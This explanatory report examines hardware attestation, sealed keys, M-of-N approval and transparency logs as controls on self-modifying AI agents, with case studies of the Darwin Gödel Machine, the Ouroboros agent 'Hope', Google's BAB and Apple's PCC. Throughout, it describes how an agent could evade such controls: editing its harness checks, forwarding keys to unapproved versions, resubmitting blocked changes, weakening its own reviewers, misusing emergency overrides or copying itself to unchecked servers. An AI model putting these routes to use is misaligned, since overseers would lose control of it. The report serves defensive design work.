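# Hardware attestation and multi-signature approval as controls on self-modifying agents

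## How a machine can refuse to run unapproved software

Remote attestation lets a computer give another computer evidence of what software it is running, by signing a statement with a key held in its hardware. Multi-signature approval makes an action valid only when a set number of named key holders have signed it. Both techniques are older than today's AI agents, but together they could be used to control self-modifying agents, which are AI systems that can change their own code, prompts, tools or choice of model and then run the changed version.

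A self-modifying agent typically consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness is code stored in ordinary files, so an agent with permission to write files can rewrite it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a control that lets an agent write new versions of itself but limits what they can do, and includes tests with one such agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine. A version gets the keys it needs to spend money, open stored data or call outside services only after several outside parties have signed its exact contents and the hardware has shown that it is running those contents.

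An agent that can edit its harness can disable an approval check placed there, although putting the check there would be simpler. If the harness compares each new version with a list of approved versions and stops when it finds no match, the agent can delete that code or add its new version to the list, then restart. It might do this without intending to evade the check. For example, an agent instructed to make its code faster might remove the check because it is slow.

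It is easy to place a check where the software being checked can interfere with it, as two published designs show. In the simulation behind *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved values before the model runs, and blocks the run if anything differs. The comparison happens in the same process as the rest of the simulation, and the paper acknowledges that signing the result would add nothing, because no separate party produces the measurement. In one set-up in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), each program hashes its own code and writes the result into a resettable register in a security chip. The chip signs the register, but the signature shows only what the register held at that moment, and a rewritten program could put its predecessor's hash there.

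The check that blocks unapproved software has to sit somewhere the agent cannot modify. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A self-modifying agent must also be unable to edit any part of that base.

### Hashes, signatures and approval by several parties

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. According to NIST, the US standards institute, any change to the input of a secure hash function produces a different digest with very high probability. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, or an input that matches a digest chosen beforehand. A hash can therefore identify one exact set of bytes, but it doesn't show how much two versions differ. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a back door both produce an unrelated digest,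 so a control built on hashes treats every edited version as new software.

A digital signature ties such a name to a person or organisation. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. In practice people sign the hash of a file, so a signature on one version is not valid for any other. The signature does not show whether the signer read or understood the file.

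M-of-N approval requires such signatures from at least M of N approvers before an action is valid. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls the principle of requiring more than one key separation of privilege, and credits the observation to R. Needham in 1973. If a lock needs two keys, different people or organisations can keep them, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reproduces this passage. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a prescript as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which makes room for human judgement about whether they need it. Approval of an agent's new version is a prescript in this sense.

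For a given N, raising M reduces the risk of approving a bad version but increases the risk of blocking a good one. With three of five, two dishonest approvers can't get a bad version through on their own, and a good version can still pass if two approvers are ill or lose their keys. Suppose each approver wrongly signs a harmful version one time in ten. If they err independently, the chance that at least three of the five sign it is about 0.9%. If all five rely on the same misleading summary, their errors are no longer independent, and the chance rises towards 10%.

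There are two ways to build the rule. A program can check M separate signatures against N public keys, or each approver can hold a piece of a single private key, so that enough of them must act together to produce a signature. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites submissions for the shared-key kind and requires their output to be interchangeable with that of an ordinary scheme. Existing hardware, which expects one signature, therefore needs no change. But the signature does not generally reveal which approvers took part, which an investigator would want to know after a bad approval. The work is at an early stage, and NIST scheduled a third round of preview talks for September and October 2026.

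### Measured boot, sealed keys and remote attestation

Signatures on a hash are useful only if something trustworthy can establish the hash of the software actually running. A measurement is a hash of the software loaded on a machine, recorded by hardware or by a layer below that software. Measured boot is the usual way to obtain one. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe a device with a start-up program in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. Each layer measures the next before starting it. The start-up program signs its record of the bootloader or locks it away, so that the bootloader cannot alter the record. The kernel can measure applications in the same way, and an agent would normally run as one. If the agent rewrites its own files, the layer beneath hashes the result at the next start and stores the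 record where the agent cannot alter it.

Changes made after startup are harder to catch. Linux has a module called the Integrity Measurement Architecture that can measure software while the machine runs, but somebody has to configure it with a suitable policy first (*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, 2026).

On rented machines there is the added difficulty that the cloud company controls the layers below the customer's software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes most of those layers from the picture. It is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates so that, in the definition of *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), even the host's operating system and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) cannot read or modify it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain one widely available design in detail. A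 small separate processor on the AMD chip, with its own firmware, builds up the measurement as it loads the virtual machine's memory page by page:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each step uses the previous step's result, so changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest. The hypervisor can run or stop the virtual machine at any time, but it cannot change the digest.

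A sealed key is a secret that the hardware, or a separate key service, releases only to software with an approved measurement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs such a key service, and its *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes how a customer writes the hash of an approved image into the policy that governs a key. The service then allows decryption only when a valid signed document from the enclave (Amazon's name for its isolated environment) contains the same hash. According to other AWS documentation, the service also encrypts its reply to a public key in that document, so a host machine that relays the reply cannot read the secret.

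Remote attestation produces that signed document. The process starts with a challenge, a random number called a nonce. The challenged machine returns its measurement and the nonce under a hardware-backed signature, and the nonce shows that the response is not a recording of an earlier one. In AMD's design, the signing key is derived from secrets fused into the individual chip and from its firmware version, and AMD's certificates authenticate the key. The recipient must check the signature and confirm that the measurement is the expected one, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the nonce is correct. Asad and colleagues warn that a correctly signed report with the wrong nonce may be a replay.

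The Internet Engineering Task Force's RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al., January 2023) gives the participants in attestation standard names. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with known-good measurements, called reference values, and produces a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to hand over a key. One organisation can play more than one role, and a key service is often both verifier and relying party. In a multi-signature scheme, the approvers supply the reference values.

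In RFC 9334's passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to several relying parties. A self-modifying agent could obtain a result as one version, restart as another and keep using the old result, unless it expires quickly or works only with a private key that disappears when the old version stops. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier itself, which makes old results harder to reuse.

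RFC 9334 is informational and prescribes no data formats. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a 2025 proposed standard for the tokens that carry attestation claims. Two specifications for the verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026.

### From version A to version B

Suppose version A of an agent runs in a TEE and has the measurement a1. It holds a key, sealed to a1, that opens a customer database. Five approvers each have a signing key, and any three can approve a new version. The key service keeps a list of approved measurements, which so far contains only a1.

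1. Version A writes a new version of itself, B. Nothing prevents this. B's measurement is b7, which anyone who has the files can work out.
2. The agent shuts down and the machine starts B. The hardware measures what it loads and records b7.
3. B asks the key service for the key. The service sends a nonce, and B returns a hardware-signed report with the nonce and b7 in it. The signature is valid, but b7 is not on the list, so the service refuses. B is running and can compute, but the database stays shut.
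4. The approvers receive B's source code, build it themselves and confirm that the result has the measurement b7. Three of them sign b7. One declines and one is on holiday.
5. The key service checks the three signatures against the five public keys it knows and adds b7 to its list.
6. B asks again, with a new nonce, and gets the key.

Version B cannot pass for version A at step 3. The security processor fills in the measurement, so B cannot request a report containing a1. B also cannot reuse an old report from version A, because that report contains an old nonce.

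A real system also has to keep version A in the example from passing the key to version B. If A can read the key as plain data, it can copy the key into B's files or post it somewhere for B to collect, and B then needs nobody's approval. It is safer if the agent never sees the key, and the key service or a measured layer beneath the agent performs each operation on request, checking the measurement every time.

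The old entry, a1, can stay on the list or be removed. Keeping it allows a quick rollback to A if B turns out badly, but also lets an attacker restart A and exploit whatever fault B was meant to repair.

The operator must also restrict who can edit the list of approved hashes. Amazon's policy condition compares hashes but doesn't count signatures, so the operator has to add a component that verifies three approvals and give only that component permission to change the policy. *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, documentation from the software vendor Anjuna, warns that if account-wide access rules govern the key, any administrator of those rules can write one that bypasses the attestation condition. That administrator could then give unapproved software access to the key without the consent of any of the five approvers.

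Instead of listing exact image hashes, a key service's policy can name the certificate that signed an image, according to Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation*. New versions then work once someone signs them, without a policy update. But whoever controls the signing key controls every future version, so it would make sense to split that key among the approvers with a threshold scheme.

### Where the refusal happens

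In the example B starts and then finds itself without a key. Some systems refuse earlier than that, and others later.

Under secure boot, a machine will not start unapproved code. Its firmware holds one or more public keys and passes control only to software with a valid signature from a matching private key. AMD's virtual machines have a similar optional feature, the Identity Block. The owner signs the expected measurement in advance, the chip's security processor compares it with the actual one at the end of loading, and the virtual machine does not run if the two differ. Asad and colleagues observe that without the block, a verifier discovers a modified image only after it has executed. However, the hypervisor supplies both the block and the public key for checking it, so a dishonest host could omit the block or substitute its own. To detect this, someone outside still has to check the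 hash of the signing key in the attestation report.

Secure boot is the strictest arrangement because unapproved code never runs. It requires control over the machine, and a lost signing key or a faulty signature check can leave the computer unable to start.

Withholding keys is less restrictive because the new version can still run. Approvers can see how it behaves in tests before they decide, which is useful when the change is hard to judge from the code. But the new version also has a processor, perhaps a network connection, and any password that nobody sealed. How much harm it can do depends on how many of the things it needs are protected by the sealed key.

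The last arrangement relies on outsiders to refuse to deal with a machine running unapproved software, without restricting the code or its keys. Birkholz and colleagues give the examples of a bank whose systems transact only with machines known to be in a good state, and of power grids and chemical plants that accept commands only from attested requesters. This works even when the agent runs on a stranger's computer. But every counterparty that matters must check, because an agent that one bank turns away can try another.

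### What attestation proves

A correctly verified report from an AMD chip shows that genuine AMD hardware with a particular firmware version loaded a particular set of bytes, and that the software then supplied certain data, such as the nonce. It does not show that the bytes are safe, because the measurement is, as Asad and colleagues write, "identity, not behavior". If the approved image contains a back door, the measurement covers the back door too and still matches the approved value.

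The report also doesn't cover what happens after loading. This matters more for an AI agent than for most programs, because a language model acts on the text it reads. Version B could read a web page with hostile instructions and start leaking customer records, and its measurement would still be b7.

Researchers have tried for years to attest something closer to behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes how this work began with the state of a machine, moved on to higher-level properties and information flows, and then to checking programs as they run. The paper's own system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised task. This is a useful addition, but it covers only what someone has observed and written a limit for. Hash-based attestation can show that the running code is the code the approvers signed, but it leaves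 them to judge whether that code is acceptable.

### Four conditions

Whether the whole arrangement controls a self-modifying agent depends on four things, and every deployment or proposal has to answer for each of them.

The hash must cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, or the agent can change itself without changing its measurement. In a typical AMD launch, the hash covers the firmware, the kernel and its settings, a small start-up file system and the processor's initial state. It leaves out disks that the system mounts later, code that it downloads and any changes in memory. An agent that kept its prompts on an ordinary disk could therefore rewrite them and still be measured as a1. Designers can extend the chain to the disk by having the measured kernel check it block by block against a known hash. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that goes further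 and measures the monitoring layer, the agent's code, the language models, the small add-on files that adjust those models, and the user's input. Other designs deliberately measure less. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hash covers a public wrapper but not the private agent, which the wrapper takes as an input.

An attestation report is trustworthy only if the key that signed it is secret, and researchers have already extracted the secret from which this key is derived from one generation of AMD server chips. The trusted computing base includes the manufacturer's design, firmware and key management. It also includes whoever has physical possession of the machine, since AMD's design does not claim to withstand someone who opens the case with the right equipment. An agent cannot carry out such a physical attack by itself, but it might find a person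 who can.

Approvers must know what they are signing, but the signing device receives only a string like b7, which nobody can read. To connect that string with source code, they need a reproducible build, a process that turns the same source into the identical binary every time. Asad and colleagues mention that even a timestamp inside a file or a dependency without a fixed version is enough to change the measurement. Approvers also need a display that the agent cannot influence and enough time to read. If an agent produces ten new versions a day, they may start signing without reading.

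Finally, the agent must have nowhere useful to run outside the scheme. Withholding the key won't stop version B if it can copy itself to an ordinary rented server, where nobody will check its measurement, pay for that server with money it already controls, and reach the same services with unsealed passwords. An agent loses a great deal by leaving if its sealed key opens the only copy of its memory and its only bank account, but very little if all it needs is a processor and a web connection.

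## Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own code under automated review

Researchers already run agents that write new versions of themselves and then use them, and each of these systems needs a rule for deciding which versions to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses scores on coding tests instead.

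The experiment began with one agent, a fixed language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive as a possible parent, and stronger versions go on to larger sets of up to 200 tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. The first agent solved 20%.

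The agents could change their own tools and working methods, but not the process that maintained the archive and chose the parents. Proposing a change was therefore separate from approving it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by defining proposed and adopted configurations separately, with the old configuration staying in place unless the new one is accepted. Not every later system keeps these separate. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable.

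A test score is a weak form of approval because a coding benchmark will score a new version higher if it solves more tasks, even if it also leaks passwords. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a score might introduce vulnerabilities. They ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and did not use the resulting agents in real software development.

### How an edit becomes part of the running agent

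Ouroboros does work with the public, and it adds a review of each change. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe an agent whose prompts, tools and core code sit in a version-controlled repository. An accepted change, or commit, becomes part of the program that handles later tasks. A change takes the following path:

1. The agent edits its files and stages the change, which means marking the exact edits that it wants to commit.
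2. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, runs preflight checks on the version number, the limits on data and the size of the code.
3. The software records a fingerprint of the staged change.
4. A panel of language models reviews the change against the agent's constitution, a document of numbered principles that the agent reloads for every task. The change cannot pass cleanly if the panel falls short of its quorum.
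5. The software takes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if the two differ.
6. The change enters the repository.

The second fingerprint stops the agent from showing the panel one change and committing another. Any further edit also cancels the review, just as editing a file invalidates a signature on its hash.

The owner decides how much the agent may change. In "light" mode, it cannot edit its own repository. In "advanced" mode, it can make ordinary edits but cannot change the files that govern its behaviour. In "pro" mode, it can edit those files too if the change passes review. A separate setting determines whether another reviewer looks at the whole repository, which could reveal problems that the edited lines alone don't show.

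The emergency stop is outside this process. A supervisor program reads the operator's `/panic` command before the agent handles any message, and ends all of the agent's processes. The spending limit is also external, and the agent cannot raise it with its ordinary tools.

### The record of Hope

Hope is the longest-running Ouroboros agent that its developers have publicly documented. Since February 2026 it has talked to about 3,600 people through channels including Telegram, Discord, email and voice calls. People can report faults and suggest features, but Hope decides which changes to make. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a check for duplicates, which passed review.

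By 6 August 2026, Hope had run for 161 days. Razzhigaev and colleagues count 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing and 1,085 self-modification commits, and report that the agent wrote 94.2% of its commits. They also give a "recent" block rate of 63.5%, but not the dates it covers. At that rate, only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts would have passed, far fewer than the 1,085 commits. Either the panel used to block a smaller share of attempts, or some commits were never counted as reviewed attempts. The review figures come from a redacted export of the developers' own records.

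A high block rate shows that the panel refuses changes, but it is weaker evidence of how many bad changes get through, because an agent can revise a blocked change and submit it again. If a panel wrongly passes a certain harmful change one time in ten, and each review is independent, the change has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five submissions. The paper does not report how often Hope resubmitted blocked changes, or how many accepted changes later proved harmful.

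The developers recorded no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they don't state how often anyone tried to shut it down, so the finding is hard to weigh. They describe one incident in which something deleted nearly all of the agent's uncommitted files, and a rescue mechanism already in its code started before an operator reset the system. They conclude that an agent's own means of preserving its work may evolve, but the supervisor must always be able to halt, replace or roll back the agent.

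### Weaknesses in the review

Hope is a single lineage, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge, and a second agent under the same rules might develop differently. They also warn that the language models on the panel can share blind spots with the agent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of this from reviews of scientific papers, where pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for pairs of humans. Reviewers who notice the same things probably also miss the same things, although the study did not test this on code. If so, a panel of several models gives less protection than its number of votes suggests.

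The review logic sits in the same repository that the agent edits, behind protections that "pro" mode relaxes. A change that weakens the review has to pass the existing reviewers only once, and every later change then faces the weaker version. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. Keeping one unsafe skill harms later tasks, but altering the procedure for admitting skills can let many future updates skip the security checks.

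Hope has already changed part of its own review process. Its in-depth reviews of itself kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model, so Hope wrote a new method that selects files by how closely they connect to the rest of the code. The repair seems sensible, but the agent's own code now influences which files a reviewer sees.

Two further gaps are deliberate. Recovery operations can restore an earlier reviewed state without a new review, which is useful in an emergency but can bring back an old fault. Whether the restored version should also regain its old powers is a separate question. The owner can also turn off the whole-repository review. That is reasonable for someone running their own agent, but a bank or a customer dealing with the agent would have to trust the owner's settings.

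### What hardware and outside approvers would add

Ouroboros checks a change before committing it. A hardware-anchored gate would also check the running software each time it requested a key, and would refuse any version that someone altered after the review or that the agent committed without a review. The approvers' signatures and the list of approved measurements would be on machines that the agent cannot edit, so a weakened review panel could recommend a bad change but not authorise it.

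The most useful key to withhold would probably be the one that gives access to the language model. Ouroboros uses models from outside providers, so without that key a new version of the harness could run but would have no model to direct it. The key service would have to make the model calls itself and restrict them to named models. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that an agent able to choose its own provider might switch to a more capable or less restricted model while its interface stayed the same.

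Outside approvers would also prevent the owner from deciding alone. If the measured software included the owner's settings, switching off a review would change the measurement and require new signatures.

The measurement would not cover everything that shapes Hope's behaviour. A provider can update a model without any change to the harness. Hope also had 227 MB of published memory files by August, and an agent that talks to people all day constantly adds to its memory. Including the memory in the measurement would create a new version to approve after each conversation, but leaving it out would allow a bad instruction to be stored there without approval.

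### The approvers' workload

Hope's 1,522 attempts over 161 days average about 9.5 a day. If three approvers each spent 30 minutes on every attempt, they would need about 14 person-hours a day, or 99 a week with no days off. The 30 minutes is an assumption and may be too short for a change to a program of 175,755 lines. If the approvers saw only changes that the automated panel had passed, they would review about 3.5 a day at the recent block rate, which would take roughly five person-hours a day.

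A company could hire people to do this, but keeping their attention is harder. There is recent evidence on this from ordinary software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI tools. They examined 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

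People responded by reviewing less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

Hope's approvers would have much more to review than that. With five approvers taking turns and three signing each change, each would review about 170 attempts a month. They could review full-time, whereas the company's engineers also had to write code. But an approver who usually signs without comment adds little to an automated panel, even if the signature is valid and the hardware works.

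There is some evidence that lighter review does little harm. He et al. found that the share of changes developers later reversed did not rise, which they interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that reversals miss many defects and incidents. Reversals are an even poorer guide for a self-modifying agent, where the main worry is a rare change that expands the agent's powers or weakens its controls. Such a change might work well for months and give nobody a reason to reverse it.

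### Asking people to approve less

Grouping changes could reduce the work. The agent could develop freely in a test environment, without its sealed keys, and submit one combined version a week. Approvers would read the final code and skip edits the agent had already replaced. If each of three approvers needed four hours, the weekly total would be 12 person-hours instead of 99. But urgent repairs would have to wait, and a harmful line is easier to hide among 66 changes than in one. Rejecting a single change could also mean discarding later ones that depend on it. Zhou and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which early adoption uses fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader checks but delays the benefit.

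Another approach is to grade changes by risk. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests that rewording a prompt could count as low risk and changing how the agent retrieves memories as medium risk. Changes to financial workflows, access to sensitive data or safety controls would be high risk and could require human approval. If one in ten of Hope's attempts were high risk, three approvers would need about 1.4 person-hours a day to review them. Automated reviewers could sign the rest. The AIGA draft protocol similarly combines AI reviewers with escalation to humans. He and colleagues also advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

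Assigning the grades is the difficult part, because someone or something has to read the change first, and the agent must not control that step. A sensible rule would place any edit to the review, the grading or the list of approved versions in the highest tier, however trivial it looks.

Evidence thresholds are a third option, and would filter out changes before they reach a person. Lonkar separates the part of the system that proposes changes from the part that audits them. The agent freezes a candidate version, and the auditor compares it with the current one on tasks the agent has not used to develop it. The candidate must show a worthwhile gain on at least one chosen objective. It must also lose no more than a set amount on each protected ability, measured against a fixed reference version so that small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed. Mandatory rules, such as limits on permissions,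 apply whatever the score.

The auditor does not take the average gain at face value. It calculates a cautious lower estimate:

lower estimate = average measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − allowance for a scorer that is too generous

Here n is the number of fresh tasks and e is the accepted chance of error for that part of the test. Lonkar shrinks e with each candidate, in proportion to 1/j² for the j-th, so the total chance of ever accepting a bad candidate on statistical grounds stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%. To address repeated submission, the count never resets after a rejection, so each new attempt faces a stricter test.

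It also requires many tasks. With a 5% limit, one objective, one protected ability and 200 tasks, the largest set that the Darwin Gödel Machine used in its search, the square-root term alone deducts 22 percentage points from the first candidate's gain. By the 1,522nd attempt it deducts 44 points, and reducing that to two points would take nearly 98,000 fresh tasks for a single change. Few edits to an agent produce gains larger than these deductions, so Hope would have to submit far fewer candidates or accept a looser guarantee.

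Lonkar tested the method only in simulation. When the scorer overrated candidates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gate without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. The corrected gate accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 tasks per test it also rejected about a third of the good ones. Neither gate would reliably catch a back door triggered only by a secret phrase, because ordinary test tasks would never contain the phrase and the average score would not change.

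After the audit, Lonkar's method runs the candidate as a canary, a trial with limited users, tools or spending. The candidate may not modify itself during the trial, because it would no longer be the version that passed the audit. Sealed keys could enforce those limits. An automated signature might release the key for public chat, while the keys for email and payments would require three human signatures. Approvers would then focus on the versions that could do the most damage. However, even a chat-only version of Hope could mislead users, and restoring the old version would not undo that.

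## Checks before deployment at Google and Apple

Google and Apple already stop their own programmers from deploying unapproved code, using systems the programmers cannot edit. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks that a second person has reviewed a program before it runs with access to sensitive data. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), iPhones send data only to servers whose software appears on a public list. The companies built these systems to control employees and protect users' privacy, but both could also apply to software that an agent wrote.

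### Google's second reviewer

Borg is Google's internal system for running programs, which it calls jobs, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Search, Maps and YouTube all run on it. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week. That is about 6,600 a second, too many for people to approve each one. People review the code once, and a program checks at every launch that the job meets the rules for its service.

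Google (2019) publicly introduced Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) as a way to reduce insider risk. An employee who is not allowed to read users' data might write a program that reads it, as might someone who has stolen the employee's password. *Binary Authorization for Borg* (last updated May 2024) explains that BAB limits what one person can do alone, whether that person is malicious, has lost control of their account or was given too much access by mistake. The check would also be useful with an AI agent because it does not require anyone to work out what the agent intends.

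Most of Google's source code is in a single repository, where the owners of the affected system and at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. A locked-down build system then turns the source into a binary and signs a certificate, called provenance, that lists the source files, the dependencies, the build settings and the hash of the result. Google calls this a verifiable build. Unlike a reproducible build, it relies on the build system's signature, so the certificates could not be trusted if an attacker took over that system.

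Each job runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can reach. The service's owners write a policy stating which code and settings may use that identity. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the job complies with the policy. Borg starts the job only if it complies, even when the person who submitted it has permission to deploy that service. When Borg starts a job, it issues a cryptographic certificate that the job needs to prove its identity to other services.

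The certificate works similarly to a sealed key, since a program cannot reach protected data without it. However, Google's own software determines whether to issue it, and Google's account of BAB does not include a hardware measurement of each job. The trusted computing base therefore includes the controller and the employees who maintain it.

By default, a policy requires that Google can trace a job to readable source code, that the source is in the repository, and that the job's settings went through the same review as the code. Changing the policy also requires a review. An agent that kept its prompts in these settings could not rewrite them unnoticed or loosen its own policy alone. These rules are stricter than those of Ouroboros in "pro" mode, where the agent can edit the files that govern it once its own review panel agrees.

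### Exemptions, audits and emergencies

Google states that BAB applies to all services on Borg and that every service must have a policy. But if a service has no access to sensitive data, or has an approved exception, its policy may require only that the code is traceable, or may turn BAB off entirely. Development and testing jobs that cannot reach sensitive data also run with fewer controls. Google shares figures on compliance among its own teams, but neither the 2024 document nor Lees and Chuvakin's article gives the share of jobs that face the full check. The figure of four billion weekly launches shows how busy Borg is, but not how many of those containers passed a strict policy.

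Imported code is another gap. Google checks that a change from an outside project is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often lacks the same review controls for every change the outside developers made. An approved program can therefore contain code that no Google engineer has read.

BAB also audits jobs after they start. At least once a day, a process compares them with the current policies and alerts the owners of any that do not comply, who must then fix the problem themselves. Some services have permission to skip the check at launch, so this audit is their main protection. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began with monitoring alone and found that its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually block bad deployments from the start, apart from a short trial to check the rules. For a self-modifying agent, a daily audit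 would be a poor substitute for blocking, because a new version could copy a large amount of data in a few hours.

In an emergency, a developer can override the launch check by setting a flag and writing a justification. BAB logs the job with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google intends the override as a last resort for when a service is down and the repair cannot wait for a review, or when BAB has failed and is blocking a legitimate job.

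An agent with permission to deploy software might also be able to use this flag. Requiring a justification would do little to stop it, because language models can write a plausible reason for almost anything. The security team would receive the notification only after the code had permission to run. The agent might also cause a real emergency, for example if its last change broke the service. The operator could reserve the override for people, and give emergency versions fewer keys than reviewed ones. Often nobody would need the override, because the quickest repair is to restore the previous version, which has already passed review.

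### Apple's public list of releases

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests that need a larger AI model than a phone or laptop can run. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, and an ordinary cloud company could change what its servers do with the contents without users finding out. Apple's description of the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains how the user's device checks the server before sending anything.

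The device asks for servers that are likely to be free and receives a small selection. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each server that passes its checks. To pass, a server needs a valid certificate for its hardware and an attested measurement that matches a release in Apple's public transparency log. A server running unlisted software therefore cannot read the request. The Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's chips, protects the private keys that decrypt requests, and nobody can copy them out.

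If an Apple engineer managed to install a modified program on a server, users' phones would stop sending it requests. This refusal happens on the phone, outside the data centre. In the terms of RFC 9334, each phone is a relying party.

Apple's PCC servers run only code that Apple has signed, and the Secure Enclave loads the list of permitted code in a form that nobody can alter while the server is running. The same protection stops programs from generating new machine code and executing it, so an agent on one of these servers could not rewrite its program and run the result. It might still change its behaviour through a stored note or a setting, depending on what the measured software accepts as data. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, has captured a contents list for Apple's PCC security guide that includes two tool-using agents, one of which keeps a limited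 amount of information between requests. The list also includes settings that can change while a server runs.

Apple has no equivalent of Google's emergency flag. It left out remote login and debugging tools, and says its staff cannot bypass the privacy protections even during an outage. Engineers see only a fixed set of logs and performance figures. These limits make faults harder to diagnose, and any repair that needs new code must be signed and logged like every other release.

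### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. These logs commonly use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It signs this final hash and publishes it as a checkpoint. Changing any old entry would change the final hash, so it would no longer match the checkpoints other people had saved.

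Users can check the log without downloading all of it. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log by supplying the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the checkpoint, only about 20 for a log of a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer checkpoint extends an older one without altering it. The operator could still try to show researchers one log and a targeted user another. The remedy in *The Architecture of Accountability* (Open Source Summit North America, 2026) is to have independent parties, called witnesses, verify the log's consistency and so prevent these split views.

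A log can help phone owners detect malicious software even when its signature is valid. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* considers an attacker who has stolen the key that signs software for Google's Pixel phones. The attacker can sign a malicious version, but an owner who checks the log will not find it there. Adding an entry is a separate process from signing, so the attacker would have to break into both. This resembles a rule that requires two signatures, except that one company controls both processes and could use them together.

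The log also does not distinguish good software from bad. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks that the operator is running the log honestly from the check that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do some of these checks and assume they have done them all. A back door that Apple signed and listed would pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so someone would have to study the software to find it.

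### What outside researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced research tools that run on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can list the releases, check the consistency of the log, download the binaries and start a release in a virtual machine. They can also send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it responds. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any privileges the attacker wants, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

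Apple has published source code for only some PCC components, including those that create and check attestations. Researchers therefore cannot rebuild a complete release from source and compare the hashes. They have to analyse the other components as compiled programs, which is slower and more likely to miss problems. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) mentions this partial release alongside open-source firmware from AMD, Intel and Arm, and a published audit of AWS's Nitro architecture. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use.

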